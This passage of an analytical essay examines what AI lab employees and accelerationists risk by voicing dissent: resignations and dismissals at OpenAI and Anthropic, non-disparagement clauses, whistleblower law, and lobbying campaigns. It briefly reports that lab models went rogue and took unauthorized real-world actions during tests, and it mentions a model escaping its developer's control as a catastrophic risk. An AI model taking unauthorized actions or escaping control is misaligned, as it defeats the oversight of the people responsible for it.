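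The clause may explain some of the silence around earlier departures. William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, left in February 2024. When someone asked him why, he replied "no comment", but later that year he criticized the company openly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and on forecasting AI progress, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement so that he could keep criticizing the company. He said his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million and estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. If Kokotajlo had thought there was even a 5% chance of losing his, his expected loss from refusing would have been $85,000, while signing would have cost him no money.

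After Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the provision on cancelling equity should never have existed, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and that Altman had signed, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the clause was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore did not have to forfeit his shares. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario "AI 2027".

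In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They asked companies not to enforce non-disparagement clauses against people who raise concerns about risk, and to let staff raise them publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The same month Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. He said it was removing them and that people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns.

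These changes did not affect confidentiality, so a former researcher can now call OpenAI reckless but still cannot freely publish internal test results that might prove it.

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years researching how to train models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood it well, he wrote, but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he considered the companies'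 safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered Coxon directly. Nolan reports that executives at both companies answered such criticism in general terms, arguing that safety and capability do not inherently conflict because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. Two of Coxon's senior colleagues agreed with him on the facts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated in a reply to Coxon that the risk of extinction within the next decade was above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also said that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably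 align them.

Neither man appears to have suffered for this, which suggests that Anthropic lets staff express a lot of alarm. But Nolan later reported that the company had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own share prospectus, so a high estimate of the danger is hardly dissent there. Hubinger's estimate was not extreme among machine-learning researchers either. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

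Hubinger came closer to dissent when he said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, though he also said it was trying its best. Learning how much disagreement Anthropic accepts would require seeing what happens to an employee who wants to keep the job but says publicly that the company makes the world more dangerous and should stop. Yoshua Bengio has appealed to safety-minded staff to leave, and if they did, the people most likely to try this would be gone.

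The documented consequences for Coxon are the loss of his job, the end of a career he chose to give up, and attacks from strangers online. He still has an audience, and in November he spoke to the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff at OpenAI also spoke up that week. On 10 September Mikita Balesni wrote that he worked there and saw more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans. A day later his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, responding to Coxon's departure, warned of the danger of rushing towards self-improving AI.

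About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers. It told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI did not name the organisation or describe the material. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) says that no reporting it reviewed connected the dismissals to the researchers' public warnings.

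Although the timing looks suspicious, it would not be surprising even if OpenAI did not care about its employees' opinions, because the same worry about AI could have caused both the warnings and the alleged breach. People who are very worried about AI are more likely than their colleagues to warn the public and to show an outside safety group something they are not supposed to share. To tell whether OpenAI punished dissent, one would need to know how it treats equally serious breaches by employees who have never criticized it.

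Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, made a similar point. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets without limit, but he said the kind of information involved was crucial to judging whether such a damaging step was justified. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping that secret. While it does, its remaining staff cannot tell whether they would be safe if they spoke as Korbak did while following every rule, so some will probably say less.

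In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had sent a safety document to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

### David Robinson's essay

Two days after news of the dismissals, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

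Robinson objected to OpenAI's culture more than to particular rules. He argued that its method of releasing products, watching for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and said they tried to make good choices.

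OpenAI did not attack Robinson. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), a company spokesperson listed improvements, including tighter security in testing and more work with outside testers, and said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a model that failed its safety tests. The cancellation supports the claim that OpenAI sometimes stops for safety reasons, but it also fits Robinson's description of a company that finds problems late, because the launch was already planned when the model failed.

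The published reactions come mostly from outside OpenAI. The researcher J. Nathan Matias, who knows Robinson, called him one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knew. Matias (2026) wrote that people should take notice if Robinson thought a problem could not be solved from the inside. A less sympathetic person on X wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. A commenter on Hacker News joked that people find their voice once they have made enough money.

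Savings reduce what a person can lose by speaking out, so the staff who speak first may be the ones who can best afford to. This does not make their warnings false, and a former employee who still holds shares loses money if the criticism lowers the shares' value. Disclosing these financial interests would help readers judge both influences. Apart from giving up his job, Robinson has not reported any personal loss.

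### What Shaya Zarkesh saw after leaving

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He explained why on 26 November in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He argues that Anthropic has sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier itself and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He also thinks that Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

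He argues that Anthropic justifies racing largely by distrusting whoever would otherwise lead, which gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of rivals. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic leads and 30% if a rival does, and that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead add 3 percentage points by making everyone hurry. Racing then looks worthwhile, because 23% is lower than 30%. But if the staff came to think slightly better of OpenAI, and put the risk from its lead at 22%, racing would look harmful and they would lose the justification for their work.

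Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have done harm. He questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but he writes that he "didn't fully appreciate" his own motivated reasoning until he left. He thinks such biases are especially hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them. He had called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he was still there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

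Like Bengio's, his account describes motivated reasoning, not preference falsification. An anonymous survey can uncover an opinion someone is hiding from colleagues, but not a doubt the person has never fully formed. If Zarkesh is right about himself, a company could threaten nobody, let everyone speak freely and still have staff whose views on risk depend partly on where they work.

But people who leave also have a decision to justify. Over the next three months, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and became more certain that he was right to leave. He may have escaped one group's bias, absorbed another's, or done some of both. Researchers could learn more by recording employees' views while they work at a lab and again a year after they leave, then comparing the changes with those among people who stayed.

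Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to Zarkesh's letter. The letter praises the company's safety research, its work on regulation and its decision to delay its next big training run, and this praise may have made a rebuttal unnecessary. Zarkesh does not mention losing friends, money or opportunities.

### Whether one departure leads to another

The departures of 2026 could be a cascade like those in Granovetter's threshold model, with each person who spoke out making it easier for the next. They could also be separate responses to the same news, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had both taken unauthorized actions in the real world during tests.

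There is some evidence that earlier departures influenced later ones. Futurism reported that when the safety researcher Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in late 2024, she wrote that the exit of Miles Brundage, a close colleague, had spurred her decision. OpenAI had also dissolved their team when Brundage left. His departure made staying less attractive to Campbell, but it did not necessarily make speaking out safer. The same may be true of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 after Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Kokotajlo named at least eight of them to Fortune.

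Departures close together may also have little to do with one another. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within about a week in February. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic over a range of connected crises, not just AI, and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT. If 5% of Anthropic's roughly 5,000 employees left in a year, about five would leave each week. A cluster of announcements may therefore partly reflect how many departing employees go public and how many of them reporters notice.

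The dates in 2026 suggest that Coxon had more influence on who spoke out than on who left. Hubinger, Marks and Wang responded to him within days, and Balesni and Korbak spoke out in the same week. But Zarkesh had probably resigned before Coxon's post. He waited until November to explain himself, when "recent events" made him feel he had to. Robinson said he agreed with colleagues who had left before him, but he based his argument on OpenAI's own failures.

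Even the effect on whether staff speak out is hard to separate from the effect of other events. In July, before any of these resignations, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Once the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also backed a slowdown, asking for one was less risky for staff. A cascade of people speaking out can also stall. If OpenAI's staff took the three dismissals as a warning, the next person there to speak out would have expected a higher penalty than Korbak did. Robinson's essay is poor evidence against this, because he was already leaving and had probably written it before the dismissals became public.

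### What the law protects

Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The "Right to Warn" letter criticized this gap in 2024. California partly closed it with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 forbids developers of the largest AI models to retaliate against a *covered employee*, someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion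 of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The employee must also report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, if the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

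Other laws cover some of what SB 53 leaves out:

| Law | What it protects | Does it cover an opinion about AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety staff who report a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Not by itself |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior | No |
| Federal law on publicly traded companies | Staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders | Only if the company misled investors about the risk |
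| California's law on employees' political activity | Supporting a candidate or a political cause | Possibly, if the employee is campaigning for a law |

The federal protection became more useful to Anthropic's staff when the company listed its shares in November. Under the California law on political activity, an employee who campaigns for a legally required pause might have a better claim than one who only states a P(doom), but it is unclear how courts would treat a campaign against the employer's own main product. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, but they too do not cover opinions.

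SB 53 would have given little protection to the people in this section. Coxon trained models, so he was probably not a covered employee, and he addressed the public instead of an official. Robinson probably was covered, but the law does not protect disclosures to a magazine. It also does not protect disclosures to private organisations that evaluate models, so it would not help the three dismissed researchers if they did share information with one, even if that information revealed a serious danger. An employee with the same concerns would be much safer taking evidence about a particular model to the attorney general.

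The act also protects only people who report danger. A safety researcher who concludes that the risk is much lower than the company says has nothing to report under it, and neither does an employee of a small non-profit that trains no frontier models. If either lost a job for that opinion, they would have to rely on their contract or general employment law.

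## Changing sides among accelerationists and techno-optimists

Accelerationism developed more on Twitter (now X) than in shared houses and offices. A supporter who begins to fear AI therefore risks losing different things than a dissenting safety researcher in Berkeley does. Few such supporters have publicly described losing anything. This may be because accelerationists are more tolerant, or because fewer people have left and written about it.

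### The manifesto and its enemies

On 16 October 2023, Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. It is 5,200 words long, and Fortune (2023) counted the phrase "We believe" 113 times. Andreessen wrote that technology is the solution to environmental damage and that AI is a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics.

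404 Media reported that he also listed the movement's enemies, which he called "not bad people—but rather bad ideas". The list included existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management. He argued that slowing AI lets people die whom it could have saved, and is therefore "a form of murder".

Some of these ideas, such as "trust and safety", are also the names of jobs, so it is hard to condemn the ideas without condemning people. Anyone who sincerely believes that delay is murder will also find it hard to stay friendly with a colleague who starts campaigning for a pause. Holly Elmore reasons in much the same way from the opposite premise.

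The list also excludes many people who love technology. A columnist in Fortune (2023) wanted the abundance Andreessen promised but thought risk management and ethics could help steer towards it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published counterarguments. Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an encyclopedia article on the essay. The block is one of the few penalties on record, and it was a small one. Patel later interviewed the heads of Meta and Microsoft.

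Andreessen's firm has not disowned the essay. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode in which its two founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), discussed the essay.

### "Doomer", "decel" and the profile tag

Accelerationists mainly call their opponents "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, or "decels", people who want to slow technology down. They use both terms loosely, so an engineer who wants an outside test before a model's release can get the same label as someone who wants to shut down the whole industry. Cautious members may therefore have a reason to avoid making even small concessions.

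"Decel" also implies a type of person. The New Atlantis describes the typical target as a Big Tech employee who chases promotions instead of making history. Accelerationists saw themselves as rebels against a fearful monoculture in the technology industry, so they saw a member who became worried about AI risk as surrendering to the establishment.

Supporters made a public commitment by adding "e/acc" to their display names. This took almost no effort, unlike following the burdensome rules of the strict churches Iannaccone described, so it was weak evidence of conviction. Removing the tag was more awkward because it appeared beside everything a supporter posted, and followers could see that it was gone.

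Accelerationists tolerated some criticism. The musician Grimes, who moves in technology circles, told the founders in a public discussion, "You are freaking people out," and warned that they were provoking calls for regulation. The New Atlantis reports no backlash against her. But she was criticising how they presented themselves, and they might have been less patient with someone who wanted regulation.

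### What a convert could lose

The table below lists what an accelerationist or techno-optimist could lose by changing sides. The entries are inferred from who controls each item, not from a survey of people who have switched.

| Possible loss | Who decides | How easily a convert could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Thousands of strangers, mostly separately | Fairly easily, if the new view attracts readers |
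| Investment | A limited number of venture capital firms | Usually, if the business is good |
| Customers | Companies that mainly want a working product | Usually |
| Political access | One administration | With difficulty, until power changes hands |

Losing followers hurts less than losing friends, except for people who earn their living from their audience. Research on the spiral of silence is consistent with this, since people were most careful about expressing their opinions to family, friends and neighbours.

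Investors could do more damage. If a founder changes his mind about AI, they normally cannot demand their money back, but they can refuse to join the next round and warn others against it. Andreessen Horowitz is large and well connected, but it has many competitors, and a rival can profit by backing a good company that others have shunned for its founder's opinions. A safety group that loses its funding from Coefficient Giving has far fewer other funders to approach.

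The closest equivalent to the safety community's dependence on one funder is companies' dependence on political access, since only the federal government can grant their export licences. But this applies mainly to large companies, and a blogger who needs nothing from the government has little access to lose.

### People who became more worried

The programmer and blogger Fernando Borretti went from being excited about AI to being, in his words, extremely concerned. He explained what changed his mind in *The Education of a Doomer* (2026).

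He had started from economic history. Machines have taken over almost all the jobs people did in 1790, and people are richer for it, so he vaguely assumed there would always be something for him to do. Then he thought about politics. Workers have power partly because they can stop working, and a government that needs nobody's labour has less reason to pay people an income or listen to them.

Borretti had also hoped that aligning AI with human values would be an ordinary engineering problem. Early chatbots seemed very human and understood morality well. But since about 2024 developers have improved models mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for succeeding at tasks. He thinks this has made them more capable, harder to understand and more likely to misbehave.

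Finally, he had assumed that people would want to stay in control. He now expects them to hand control to AI, partly because companies and countries that delegate more to it will outcompete those that delegate less, and partly because people will come to trust its judgement. He had read a post in which a college professor defended using AI to write papers, and had seen people treat ChatGPT as an oracle. He says small pieces of evidence convinced him gradually, rather than any single event.

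Borretti's essay explains why he changed his mind, not how others reacted, and he mentions no lost friends, work or readers. He also put "doomer" in the title, and an insult has little force against someone who has already adopted it. He had been an optimist, though, which is not the same as belonging to the e/acc movement.

Better-known people have made similar moves, but none is a clean case of an accelerationist who recanted:

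- Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm focused on AI safety research.
- Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, founded the Safe AI Fund. His successor there, Garry Tan, helped to popularize accelerationism.
- Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, as did Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. In September 2026 Musk joined the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in asking the industry to slow down.

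Babuschkin and Ralston put money into safety, which the founders of e/acc had said they supported. Musk had warned about AI for years before e/acc existed. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump did publicly rebuke Musk and the other executives, calling people who wanted a slowdown a negative force. All three were rich and ran companies that the government could hardly ignore.

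In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) recalls agreeing with critics who called AI a con, and thinking that young researchers who worked on rogue AI were wasting their talent. His essay attracted nearly a thousand likes. Any old allies he disappointed were sceptics who thought AI was overhyped, not people who wanted more of it.

### Why few penalties are on record

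The small number of documented penalties is weak evidence of how likely a convert is to suffer one. If 100 people leave one community, 20% of them suffer a noticeable penalty, and half of those write about it, readers will find ten accounts. If only ten people leave another community, with the same 20% risk, and one in ten of those penalized writes about it, the expected number of accounts is 0.2. Readers will probably find none and may conclude that the second community is kinder, although people who leave it run the same risk.

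Rationalists and effective altruists are better documented than accelerationists. They publish long accounts of their quarrels on searchable forums, and newspapers have investigated their houses and relationships. Accelerationists argue in short posts that soon disappear from view. Many have used pseudonyms, and someone who has never used their real name can stop posting without explanation. This protects people who change sides, but it also leaves researchers with no record of how many do.

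Looser ties probably also make leaving less risky. Someone connected to a movement only through an online account loses less by leaving than someone whose landlord, employer and closest friends all belong to it. Founders who depend on accelerationist investors are an exception, and they are also the least likely to complain in public because they may need to raise money again.

The movement had also shrunk a great deal by 2026, so there was much less to leave. The tag that marked a rebel in early 2024 had become rare on X. Believing that AI mattered no longer set supporters apart once nearly every company was using it. They had also won much of what they wanted from Washington, which left them with less to rally around. Others were disillusioned as the public began to associate AI with lost jobs and mediocre products. In these conditions, someone can drop the label without anyone seeing it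 as a betrayal. The movement's hostility to regulation continues in party politics and lobbying, where the penalties for dissent are quite different.

### Signing with the other side

In November 2026 some accelerationists signed a statement with safety advocates for the first time in years. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, signed the MisAnthropic Statement against Anthropic, as did Nate Soares and Holly Elmore. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, notes that Émile Torres, a prominent critic of Verdon's movement, also signed.

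Verdon had not adopted their view of the risk. According to Dellinger, he worries that Anthropic will use regulation to bind its competitors, and he had accused it, without public evidence, of being behind the ousting of Jensen Huang at Nvidia. The statement's wording made it easy for him to sign. People can agree with it whether they think Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI are true or nonsense, because either way they can call the company a hypocrite.

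An accelerationist therefore risked little by signing. Anthropic was already unpopular on the technology right, and accelerationists could attack it without giving up a belief or a friend. For a safety advocate with friends at the company, signing could put those friendships at risk. Some people outside both camps declined to sign for simpler reasons. Nathan Lambert, for example, believes that Anthropic seeks power but told his followers that he found the statement too strong.

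Sharing an enemy may still help, since people who have signed the same document might find it easier to talk. But it would be a much better sign that someone had changed sides if Verdon supported a limit on every developer, including the ones he likes, or if Soares opposed such a limit.

### The campaign of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic exposed the hostility between the two sides. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from the weeks around it, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posters called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked the testing group METR or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. These arguments were old, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon's announcement.

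Johnston traced much of this to a few overlapping groups:

- political organisations with ties to the AI industry, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future
- Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that political work
- the White House, and the All-In podcast, which has links to it

The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

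This is good evidence about who was posting but weaker evidence of coordination. Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the attacks, so finding them does not show that they were coordinated. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, and people who oppose regulation would have answered it quickly without being organised. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by a few on the left who think that safety fears are industry hype. Messages between the groups, or records of payments for posts, would settle the matter. Johnston also has a side in the dispute. *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists as a signer a Tyler Johnston who runs the Midas Project, presumably the same man.

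None of the organisations he named seems to have published a detailed reply to his analysis. But others have argued that the safety community was the one running a campaign. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first largely accepted Coxon's story. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) later concluded that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the labs, belonged to an organised ideological network, and had its help with his timing. Goertzel still thought Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". The press had reported that Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which would be odd if he were motivated by money.

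The online publication Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation, that DEY., a public relations firm representing many safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the claim in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Coxon had said that he was not working with any third party. An unnamed source added that the firm had booked Soares for interviews timed to overlap with the announcement. If this is accurate, somebody at the firm knew about the resignation in advance, and Coxon's denial was at best incomplete. It would not follow that the firm told him to resign or that he was wrong about the labs.

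Accelerationists are right, as Johnston concedes, that safety groups have a lot of money. Much of it pays for research rather than publicity, but funders choose which research to support, and readers are entitled to know who is paying. The same applies to accelerationist groups. A donor's interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't by itself show that the claim is false.

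The campaign could deter accelerationists from changing sides, although it mainly targeted people who had never been accelerationists. In September, an investor with private doubts about the pace of AI could see whom he would be grouped with if he voiced those doubts, and which of his business contacts would post about it.

### Money against candidates

Accelerationists and their allies can also make it risky for politicians to support regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a large fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones.

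Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs spent $50.7 million on all primaries, including $21.3 million on his. The figure for his primary overstates the attack on Bores because it includes money spent in his favour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a donor to Public First, a rival network that wants tighter rules. Bores lost in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

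The networks were more cautious after that. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million on hand. It had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. It did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

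Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was the PACs' biggest general election bet. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though Public First had an interest in saying so. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, so these results mostly reflect that industry's spending.

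Politicians' willingness to speak depends on their fear of becoming a target. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that crypto groups draw much of their power in Congress from lawmakers' belief that the groups always win, and that the groups protect this reputation by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The largest, Fairshake, supported the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If AI groups rely on a similar reputation, the November results made it less risky for a legislator who likes technology to vote for regulating it. Bores's defeat is still a warning to anyone facing a primary, where a few million dollars has more effect.

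### A "decel" president

In the summer of 2026, accelerationists' opponents and some of their allies accused the Trump administration, which the industry had helped to elect, of slowing AI down. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The process was voluntary (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*), but within weeks the government had also imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model.

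404 Media mocked the movement with the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Adam Thierer, a libertarian who studies technology policy, saw a "vibe shift" in the administration. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said its first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". If he was right, the company had lost its political access. But it had never been on the accelerationists' side, so the controls are poor evidence of how the government would treat an ally who became worried about AI.

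Trump had not adopted the safety community's view of risk either. In September he rejected the executives' call for a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China. He had become a "decel" only in the sense that his government hindered companies.

Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a Politico report that executives at frontier labs thought Trump's improvised controls were more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and that the industry, which had donated heavily to elect him, was now asking for formal regulation. This request contradicted the 2023 manifesto, but nobody seems to have been penalized for it, probably because so many companies asked together and because they wanted predictable rules, not slower progress.

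## Why middle positions are attacked from both sides

An engineer who wants outsiders to test powerful AI models before release may look like a "decel" to accelerationists and like the labs' accomplice to people who want the labs to stop. Someone who fully agreed with either group would at least have that group's support. Moderates can end up without support from either, partly because of what listeners infer about people who make moderate statements.

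### What a moderate statement suggests about the speaker

People rarely know what other members of their group privately think, so they treat public statements as clues. Suppose a safety group believes that 20% of its members are drifting towards the accelerationists. One member then says, "AI may be very dangerous, but this law would do more harm than good." The others think drifting members would say this 60% of the time, since it is a comfortable first step away from the group, and loyal members 20% of the time. Out of 100 members, 12 of the 20 drifters would say it, and so would 16 of the 80 loyal members. The chance that the speaker is drifting is therefore 12 in 28:

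P(drifting, given the statement) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

The estimated chance that the speaker is disloyal has more than doubled, to 43%, although the speaker is still more likely to be loyal. A group of accelerationists can reason the same way about the first half of the same sentence, which concedes that AI may be very dangerous. If they start from the same numbers, they also arrive at 43%.

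Suppose each group drops anyone it thinks is more than 40% likely to be drifting. A person with friends in both groups would lose both sets of friends by making the moderate statement. If the same person instead said that every lab must close tomorrow, they would lose only their accelerationist friends. The safety group would keep them, because if 10% of loyal members and 1% of drifters say such things, its estimate of the chance that the person is drifting would fall from 20% to about 2%.

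The result depends heavily on how much the group already suspected the speaker and on how often loyal members say the same thing. In each row below, drifters make the statement 60% of the time.

| Situation | Suspicion before | Loyal members who say it | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 20% | 43% |
| A trusted, long-standing member | 2% | 20% | 6% |
| Most loyal members have learned to keep quiet | 20% | 5% | 75% |
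| Loyal members say it as often as drifters | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The third row shows how suspicion can reinforce itself. If a group penalizes a moderate statement, its loyal members stop making it, and the few people who still make it are in fact more likely to be leaving. Groups can also count the same evidence twice. A second moderate statement would raise the suspicion from 43% to 69% if it were independent of the first, but someone who repeats an opinion gives the group almost no new information.

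*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one of the replies to Max Tegmark's division of the safety community, describes two kinds of people who might refuse to sign a statement against superintelligence. Some sincerely believe that humanity's best chance is for careful developers to build superintelligence first. Others, in this account, want status and have persuaded themselves of the same thing. A refusal therefore doesn't reveal which kind of person someone is. The two kinds also share communities, where the sincere ones pick up the others' reluctance to sign. The reply admits that this is oversimplified and that people fall along a spectrum.

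### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, answered Marc Andreessen's manifesto with a 10,000-word essay called "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). Buterin was enthusiastic about most technology but feared that superintelligent AI could bring catastrophe or permanently disempower humanity. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He argued that people should speed up technologies that protect them ahead of those that help them do harm, and favour technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts.

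Buterin criticized both camps. According to Unchained, he complained that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

Critics worried about AI replied that better vaccines and air filters might not be enough against a system smarter than people, and that governments might have to regulate it. According to CryptoRank, Buterin acknowledged that he had said more about encouraging good technology than about stopping bad technology, and argued that regulation could be compatible with d/acc. In January 2025 he suggested making AI users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), he also proposed a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial hardware, which could cut available computing power by 90–99%.

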